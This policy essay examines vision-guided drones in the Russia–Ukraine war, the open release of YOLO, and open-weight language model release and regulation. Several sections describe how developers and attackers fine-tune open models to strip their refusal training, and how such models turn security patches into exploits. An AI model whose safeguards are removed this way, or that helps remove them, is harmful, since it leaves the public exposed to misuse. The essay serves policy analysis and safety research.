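An FPV pilot is most likely to lose the signal in the last few hundred metres, because jammers often stand near whatever they protect and hills or buildings block the radio as the drone descends. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes Ukraine's machine-vision drones as a response to this problem. The pilot selects the target while the link works. The onboard computer then tracks the target and steers towards it, so losing the link no longer ends the attack.

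Controlling a drone through optical fibre also avoids jamming, but the cable adds weight and shortens the flight. Vision software adds only the weight of the computer that runs it. Jamming was a defence against cheap drones flown with free code, and it gave both armies a reason to add free vision models to those drones.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar 2026), a study for CSIS, reports that the Russian V2U attack drones Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile modems, but that those recovered that October and November had no modem or other means of communication. Such a drone has no communications link to jam, but its operator also cannot call it off.

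### Ukrainian modules and their hit rates

The TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is one of the best-documented guidance modules. It steers an FPV drone for the last 400 to 500 metres. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that about 20 brigades use it. DroneXL (2026) puts the price nearer $70 than $100. The company told Ukrainska Pravda that its products add 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone (*Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*, 2025). None of these accounts identifies the vision model the TFL-1 uses.

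In September 2025 Vyriy, a large Ukrainian drone maker, began mass-producing a drone with the module built in. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, chief executive of Vyriy's partner, told UNITED24 Media reporter Litnarovych that the module made strikes two to four times as effective. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches all hit. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Bondar wrote for CSIS in March 2025, makes the boldest numerical claim.

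| Measure | Result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drones that hit, with autonomous navigation | 70–80%, up from 10–20% | CSIS, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers |
| Effectiveness of strikes with TFL-1 | 2–4 times higher | The Fourth Law's chief executive |
| First test launches with TFL-1 | 10 hits out of 10 | Test data relayed by RBC-Ukraine |

None of these is an independent trial with a comparison group. The CSIS percentages don't quite match its summary, which calls the improvement three- to fourfold. An increase from 20 to 70 per cent is 3.5-fold, but one from 10 to 80 is eightfold. CSIS also counts a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a chosen point on the target. Ten hits in a row is a small sample, since a module that worked 80 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-nine chance of achieving it.

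The module would lower the cost per hit even if its makers exaggerate the hit rate. If a $500 drone hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding 20 per cent to the drone's price and only doubling its hit rate would cut that to $2,000. At a hit rate of 75 per cent, it would be $800.

It is harder to say how many drones have such guidance. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still thought that neither army was using AI drones at scale, yet DroneXL's reporter described last-stage guidance as standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet by that October. A fleet of millions could hardly have changed over in four months, even with production growing quickly, so the two accounts probably differ in what they count as AI.

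With TFL-1, a person still chooses every target. According to DroneXL, Ukraine had deliberately kept this choice with people for its long-range drones, which spend hours over civilian areas. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, quotes former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that Ukrainian forces are testing drones in Crimea that select targets themselves.

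### Russia's Molniya and V2U

Civilian engineers and volunteers designed Russia's foam-and-plywood Molniya drone in garage workshops, and the state then paid for mass production. The first model reportedly cost about $300. Bondar writes that every mass-produced version comes with basic machine vision, which uses contrast and movement to follow an object the operator has picked, without recognising what the object is. She cites roughly 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with 400 of the Lancet, an older attack drone that costs about $50,000.

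The V2U appears to select its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence said its key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). It carries a Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board and up to three kilograms of explosive. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Russia has sent it out in groups of two to about six. Marks painted on the wings may help the drones recognise one another through their cameras, though Bondar says nobody can confirm this.

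According to Bondar, the V2U "reportedly" runs a trained YOLOv5 network. This is the most specific link between an openly released model and a weapon that may pick its own targets, and it depends on one hedged sentence. It also fits poorly with her next statement, that the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category, because YOLO assigns a category to everything it detects. Still, Ukrainian specialists have analysed software from recovered V2Us, so they were in a position to know whether it uses YOLOv5.

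On 6 July 2026 a Molniya exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe an operator sent the drone to the station, where it selected a target itself, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Bondar told the New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, although her April study had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U.

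The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong. The drones in the attack, about six of them, had cameras but no antennas for an operator, and they sent out no radio signals. The Jetson inside was unencrypted, so investigators could read its code, which listed the kinds of object to attack, and its stored images of the terrain. All of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters photographed Jetsons in two of the other drones, but the New York Times article does not show the wreck of the one that killed people. The published accounts also don't name the detection model, so it may or may not have been YOLO.

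An army that launches thousands of cheap drones can tolerate many wrong targets. According to the Molfar study, the number of drones would make up for an error rate of 25 per cent. That is true only for the attacker, since the people near a wrongly chosen target suffer the consequences.

### What Joseph Redmon's withdrawal achieved

Redmon had raised concerns about military use well before this, in a public talk, *Computers can see. Now what?* (2018), and in the YOLOv3 paper, which said researchers had a "responsibility to at least consider the harm our work might be doing". A footnote disclosed that the US Office of Naval Research had helped fund him. Clark (2018) wrote in his AI newsletter that YOLO was so broadly useful that bad actors would use it too.

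In February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped computer vision research because the military applications and threats to privacy "became impossible to ignore". He was replying to a debate about whether authors should have to describe the social effects of their papers. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that specialists were better placed than authors to judge those effects. Redmon called this "a really bad argument", according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). Others thought he should have stayed and used his reputation to warn people, or moved to a field such as medical imaging.

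Other developers continued YOLO without Redmon. *YOLOv4* (2020), by Alexey Bochkovskiy and colleagues, appeared two months later. YOLOv5 followed soon afterwards and was easier to use, according to viso.ai's *YOLOv5*. Wikipedia's *You Only Look Once* lists versions up to YOLOv12 by 2025, from various researchers with no official connection to the original team. Redmon's second version was under the permissive Apache licence. Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5, offers it under either the AGPL, a copyleft licence, or a paid commercial licence. Like the GPL, the AGPL has no terms about weapons.

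Redmon also could not withdraw what he had already released. The 2024 review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* still called YOLOv3 the most popular version in the series. If the V2U does run YOLOv5, it uses a version that other people released after he left.

Keeping YOLO private from the start might have achieved a little more. In Redmon and Farhadi's own comparison, the rival detector SSD was as accurate as YOLOv3 but took three times as long. SSD could still process about 15 pictures a second, and faster chips would soon have made up the difference in speed.

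His departure therefore had no visible effect on the supply of detectors, but it did change what he worked on. Redmon is now at Ai2, a non-profit institute, where he builds models for environmental and humanitarian groups, and in 2026 he spoke at a workshop on AI for peace. One person's withdrawal cannot test his stronger claim, made in 2020, that some technologies, such as facial recognition, would not exist if enough researchers thought about the harm.

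### Open weights, images, chips and engineers

Open weights probably contributed least to the kinds of guidance that armies use most. The Molniya's basic system only has to follow a patch of the picture, which doesn't require a model trained to recognize tanks. Navigation by camera is older still. American Tomahawk missiles matched the ground against stored images in the 1980s. The Molfar study describes a Russian missile's version of this equipment, which weighs about 20 kilograms. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work, so the main change was in the hardware.

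Open models matter more when a drone has to recognise its target, because they save developers from designing and training a detector from scratch. But YOLOv3's published weights cover 80 everyday categories, including cars and people but not tanks or propane cylinders. Breaking Defense reports that Ukraine retrained public models on its own frontline data. CSIS found that companies use small sets of images from their own operations and social media, and that the military lets some companies train on its data in a protected environment. Neither army needs to publish such images, and an outsider would find them hard to replace.

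The finished software is often closed as well. CSIS says an enemy can copy a drone's hardware in weeks, while encryption makes the AI software much harder to copy. The computer at Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, which left its software exposed to copying.

Russia has continued to get American chips despite sanctions. Bondar counted 705 AI-related parts in Russian drones, and American companies accounted for 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) reported another Jetson that August, marked as produced in March 2025, three years into the sanctions. Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track each one after resale.

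Both states could have managed without YOLO, though more slowly. Russia's state aviation institute keeps its own database for training image-recognition software, and a Russian drone company sells a system for retraining detectors in the field. Start-ups and volunteer groups, which have moved fastest in this war, would have struggled more without the free models. The published weights would also be more useful to a group that attacked civilians, because they already recognise people and cars. All the documented cases so far involve the armies of two states with engineers, factories and years of combat footage.

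## Open-weight models: how release is decided and regulated

YOLO does one job, and its weights fit on a small computer inside a drone. The open-weight models that governments now argue about are large language models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks. A company that trains one can publish its weights, or keep the model closed by holding the weights on its own servers and selling access.

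### What a developer gives up

Requests to a closed model run on computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can look for misuse, ban a customer, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options.

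Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreigner, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it switched both models off worldwide. Nobody could have switched off a model whose weights had already been published. Paying customers lost access abruptly, and the risk of such a loss is one reason some businesses prefer weights they can keep.

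A developer keeps a little influence over a model after publishing its weights. Many people run open models through a hosting company, which knows what each customer is running. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could work with these hosts to monitor some uses. A developer can also ask websites to stop offering the weights. Neither step affects someone who already has a copy on a private computer. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but copies were circulating publicly by early March.

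### What a developer gains

Releasing a model's weights lets it reach more users than its developer could serve alone. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that Moonshot could still compete with larger American rivals by releasing the weights and letting other companies run the model on their own machines.

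A survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic, so its ranking leaves out most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

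Open weights also benefit users. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and a researcher can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Users also avoid most of the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models at 3.3 million hours on graphics chips, or about $6 million at early-2024 prices.

However, the developer does not earn money from every copy. It also sees less of how people use the model, which makes the next version harder to improve. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and receive support from state funds. Some of their newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

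### Marginal risk in six steps

People can misuse almost any capable model, so listing possible misuses does not settle whether to publish one. Kapoor and colleagues therefore focus on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds. Their paper's 25 authors include industry critics and staff of Meta and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They worked through two examples in early 2024.

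| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources? | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Measure the existing risk | Attackers have used automated tools for years | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already allowed this; one bot made over 100,000 images |
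| 3. List the existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first and reward people who report flaws | Social media platforms can take images down |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Non-experts can make images of a chosen person, and there are real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could improve | Models also help defenders find and repair flaws | Withdrawing the models is not feasible, but sites can remove versions specialised for this purpose |
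| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better tools, and better models will not upset the balance | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first example and considerable risk in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. As a result, none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger, though the gaps did not make the studies wrong.

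The result of step four depends largely on what the open model is compared with. If a language model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus that anyone could find with a search engine, it adds little to what the internet already provides. If the comparison is with a closed release of the same model, the result depends on how well the developer's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well.

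A developer can also compare its model with the best open model already available. This is reasonable for one release but misleading over many. Suppose each new model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Every developer can truthfully say it added only three points, yet after ten releases the public has a model that scores 30 points higher. Also comparing each release with the best open model from a fixed date would reveal the total increase.

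The low rating for software flaws should also be reconsidered. The research group Epoch AI lists an October 2026 test of the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 on its page *Open-weight models*. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A closed model might have done the same, and browser makers can respond by delivering fixes faster. But the test casts doubt on the assumption in step six that better models would not upset the balance.

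The framework has limits that its authors acknowledge. It measures known kinds of misuse, so it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also provides no way to weigh the added harm against the benefits of release, or against what is lost if the developer keeps the model private.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Developers commonly test how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but those tests cover only the version they release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimates how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a skilled attacker modified it.

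The OpenAI team imagined an attacker with expert staff, suitable data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, the team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. It then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3).

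OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It outscored human experts on one test that required long written answers, but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

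The altered gpt-oss was generally stronger in biology than the existing open models, though often only slightly. On most of the internal tests, at least one of those models already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase, but not substantially advance, what people could do in biology, and OpenAI published the weights.

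The comparison probably overstated the difference between gpt-oss and other open models, because the team gave only gpt-oss the extra training. An attacker could have improved DeepSeek R1 in the same way. The tests are weaker evidence because most are written questions about biology, and a good score does not show that someone could carry out the work in a laboratory. They also measure what OpenAI's best methods could achieve in 2025, but the weights will still be available when methods improve.

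OpenAI ran most of these tests on its own model and then made the release decision itself, and nobody could overrule it. Other developers have published less. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that Meta released its most advanced Llama models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. It also points out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing.

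### Whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can undo that training. OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss refused almost nothing, yet it kept its scores on a general science test. AISI's testers met little resistance from the open models they examined in 2026. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from the Chinese developer Zhipu's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars, which a small criminal group could afford.

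Some developers add few safeguards in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology. Users can also damage safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning that looked harmless weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often did not detect the change.

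Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text after filtering out information useful for making biological weapons. The filtering did not reduce the models' general ability, and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the kind of text removed did not restore the missing knowledge. But the models could still use such information if someone included it with a question.

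OpenAI had tried a milder version of filtering, removing about half of some biology-related data from gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained without the same cut. The two results are compatible, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. Filtering would be harder to apply to hacking, because a model needs to understand software flaws to write secure programs.

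### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The gap between open and closed models determines how long a new ability stays behind a company's safeguards. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap on 3 December by finding the first public closed model to reach each open model's score on an index that combines many tests.

On 3 December, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and it was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December with a score of 323 and was 177 days behind on 3 December. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

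| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General ability, Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, on average | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

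The lag in cybersecurity appears longer, but it may be shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The House committee says it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind. It cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Epoch AI's longer estimate may still be right, because a model can catch up at building attacks before it catches up across a wider set of tests.

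Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. All these measurements compare open models with closed models that were on sale, and Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good models privately before then.

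AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare while the most capable systems still have safeguards. That is little time for a hospital or water company that updates its computers once a year. Once open models catch up, they can be much cheaper to run. A long simulated attack on a company network cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At the developers' own prices, it would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 or $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

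The largest open models need expensive servers, so for a while they can't run on ordinary computers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models from a year or less earlier.

### Meta's licence and the Chinese military

Meta's rules for Llama prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some at the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research body, had nonetheless fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather and process intelligence. They called the result ChatBIT and had described the work openly in a paper that June.

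Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It also called the role of one outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. The second point has some force, because the researchers reported training on only about 100,000 military conversations, a small set for a language model, and nobody has shown that ChatBIT went into service. China's own open models have since overtaken Llama, so a Chinese military laboratory now has little reason to use an American model.

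Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, could use Llama. It later extended the permission to several allied countries. The ban had therefore restricted American contractors without stopping the Chinese researchers. Özcan and colleagues conclude from the episode that access to the weights matters more than the licence terms.

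### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of growing risk and act if they appeared.

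In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted published weights, following the exclusion for published material that already covered autopilot code. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply.

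The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured open models. It let each developer choose between open and closed release, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It presented them as a way to spread American technology and values abroad, and as useful to start-ups and universities that could not rely on closed models.

Kimi K3 tested that policy a year later. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). Dozens of technology companies opposed restrictions in a public letter. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

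The government continued to treat open models more leniently than closed ones. In August the White House planned a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt open ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department had demanded a licence for two closed models, even though Anthropic could monitor them and switch them off.

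On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had adopted the models for work such as customer service and coding, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen found that businesses chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

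The chairmen compare Chinese AI models with DJI's drones, which spread through American farms, police forces and utilities before the government restricted new foreign drone models. They expect AI to be harder to remove, because someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without revealing where it came from. They recommend an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

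Most of these proposals concern American dependence on China and would do little to stop a criminal or a foreign army from downloading a model. The chairmen do discuss misuse, citing break-ins at several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But barring DeepSeek from American government contracts would not have protected those banks.

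### European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the technical documents that the Act requires for regulators and business customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission does not count a licence as free and open-source if it limits the number of users. Llama's licence has such a limit, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission.

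The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. Meta said its largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly four times that many. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, developers cannot monitor every copy of an open model, so the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages them to focus on safeguards before release and on clear warnings to users. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

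China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to a list of controlled technology, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence or central government. The controls would apply when a company installs a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use it over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

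The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Moonshot would therefore not need a licence for weights it has already published, but it might need one before publishing a new model that contains restricted technology. This could give Chinese officials a say over models before release, a power American officials have not claimed. The House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

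### The case for open release

Advocates of open release want people to be able to own and change the AI they depend on. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's indigenous people, and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants in East Africa without an internet connection. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may say or do, while users of an open model can set other limits. Outside researchers can also study an open model's weights to find faults its developer missed.

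The American argument is more strategic. An article in Just Security contends that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models because they cannot afford to train their own, and that if American companies stopped publishing theirs, these users would turn to Chinese models and China would lose nothing. The heads of Nvidia and Microsoft signed the industry letter in July, and OpenAI backed it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

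Some of these companies have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to the businesses that run them, and Microsoft sells those businesses computing time. Companies that sell closed models would benefit from having fewer free competitors, though OpenAI has also published an open model. The cassava app is a good argument for small open models, but it does not show that a developer should publish a model that can hack into a bank.

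### The case for tiered release

Özcan and colleagues would let a developer publish a model after a rigorous assessment showed that its risks were manageable, and would limit access if there were credible threats of misuse. A more capable model would require more evidence. They reject a single rule for all models, noting that some of Hugging Face's ten most popular language models were about 400 times larger than others, so a rule strict enough for the largest would be pointless for the smallest.

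Others take a similar position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he has never advocated a ban on open models, but he wants mandatory safety tests for all models, open or closed, before release. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Another article in Just Security argues for model-by-model decisions instead of export controls on all open models. Such controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access without stopping domestic misuse.

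A tiered system needs tests that regulators can trust and a threshold that countries agree on, and neither exists yet. The gpt-oss study shows that a developer can do much of the testing, but that testing took expert staff and a large computing budget. A small company or university might have to rely on a public institute such as AISI to test its models. If the threshold applied only in Europe and the United States, a developer elsewhere could publish a model that would have failed, and people everywhere could download it.

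### The case for restriction

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some models likely to appear soon could be so dangerous that the risks of publishing them would outweigh the benefits. It argued that developers should keep the weights of such models private, at least at first. They could still achieve some of the aims of openness by giving outside researchers supervised access, releasing a model in stages, or letting more people take part in decisions about it.

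The main reason for caution is that publication is irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a safe model private by mistake can still publish it later. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly and developers may not notice that one has become dangerous until people have begun to misuse it.

A company that withholds a model on its own can only delay the release of an open equivalent. If OpenAI keeps a model private, Moonshot may publish one as good three or four months later. The delay hurts start-ups that want to build on the model, and it helps defenders only if they use the time, for instance by using the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers get an open one. A longer delay would need China's cooperation, and Chinese companies now have strong commercial reasons to keep publishing.

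## Which lessons carry over to AI models and which do not

Open-source autopilots and open-weight models are both files that anyone can copy, and no one can recall them after release. They differ in how they are made and in what else an attacker needs after downloading them.

| Feature | Open-source autopilot | Open-weight language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | Source code that people can read | Trained weights, often without the training data |
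| How it develops | Small public changes over many years | One finished release after expensive training |
| Who can make a leading one | Students and hobbyists | Companies with thousands of AI chips |
| What an attacker still needs | An aircraft, sensors and a payload | For some harms, only a computer and a target |
| Reach of one successful attack | People and things near the target | Possibly every system with the same flaw |
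| Main defence | Jamming the drone or shooting it down | Repairing software, and watching for intruders |
| Hardware that governments can control | Flight controllers, motors, engines | The chips that train models |

### Copies, licences and unexpected users

Model weights, like code, can't be recalled once they are published. Joseph Redmon could not withdraw YOLO, and Meta lost control of its first Llama model within weeks of sharing it with approved researchers. Larger files take longer to copy, but their size doesn't prevent copying. An installed autopilot takes up a few megabytes, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter.

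Russian users of Betaflight can install each improvement that volunteers make, but a downloaded model does not improve by itself. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, explain why outsiders can do little to develop a model further. Someone who improves an open-source program can offer the change to the original project or start a separate version, but someone who has only a model's weights can fine-tune it and not retrain it from scratch, because the developer has usually kept the training data. They compare this to trying to work out a recipe from the finished cake. A developer that regrets a release can therefore at least keep the next version private, though a competitor may publish something better.

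In both fields, licence terms mainly restrain people who are willing to follow them. Meta's ban on military use held back American contractors but not Chinese army researchers, much as a no-weapons clause in PX4 would have restrained Auterion more than the Russian army. AI developers have one extra way to enforce their terms, because a company that hosts an open model can close the account of anyone who breaks them. This doesn't affect people who run smaller models at home, because they, like ArduPilot's users, don't need a host.

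A free technology's intended users are also a poor guide to who will use it. Chris Anderson wanted to interest his children in science, and 18 years later his autopilot flew drones into Russian bombers. DIY Drones, the website he founded, has over 80,000 members. UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, observes that many communities of this kind promote responsible innovation but are hard to oversee because they are open. According to an article in War on the Rocks, open-weight models are likely to attract violent groups for the same reasons they attract start-ups: they are free, effective and able to run on fairly simple devices. An AI developer can test what a model would do for a hostile user, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so it does not have to guess who will use the model.

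### Two kinds of closed product

The Islamic State did most of its drone bombing with closed-source consumer drones, so keeping a product's software closed does not keep the product from an enemy. This lesson applies less to AI. People who bought a DJI drone had the whole machine, including its software, so they could fly it anywhere outside its no-fly zones and take as long as they liked trying to break its limits. Customers of a closed AI model can reach it only through an account, which lets the developer cut off every user, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models in June 2026.

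People can still misuse closed models or copy their abilities. A customer can lie about the purpose of a request, a thief can steal the weights, and a competitor can train its own model on the closed model's answers, as some American officials allege Chinese companies have done. The developer also has to notice misuse before stopping it. An AI company that reacted as slowly as DJI did in Iraq and Syria would lose most of the advantage of keeping its model closed.

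### Whether small groups would still gain less than states

In the drone cases, states gained more from free autopilots than armed groups did, because they also had factories, money and intelligence services. According to an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, terrorists would also need money, technical skill, infrastructure and custom software to copy Ukraine's most advanced drone tactics.

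Paterson and Khalil, writing for the same institute, report that violent plots involving drones have risen sharply over the past five years. They say 3D printing, open design files and AI-assisted navigation are making drones easier to modify and arm. More people may therefore be attempting drone attacks, even though few can match an army. The Combating Terrorism Center describes terrorist drone use as long periods of stability broken by bursts of rapid innovation. If that pattern continues, a few quiet years would be weak evidence that small groups cannot catch up with armies.

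AI could reduce the states' advantage by supplying skill, which is one of the things small groups lack. A capable model can find the mistake in a program or explain an unfamiliar manual to people building weapons, whom ArduPilot's developers refuse to help. But it cannot provide explosives, a safe workshop or the 18 months of undisturbed preparation behind Operation Spider's Web. A purely digital attack needs none of these. In 2026, for example, an attacker broke into South Korean banks, reportedly with a tool running on a DeepSeek model. The states' advantage in the drone cases is therefore a poor guide to who would gain most from an AI model that can hack.

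### Harm that needs no aircraft

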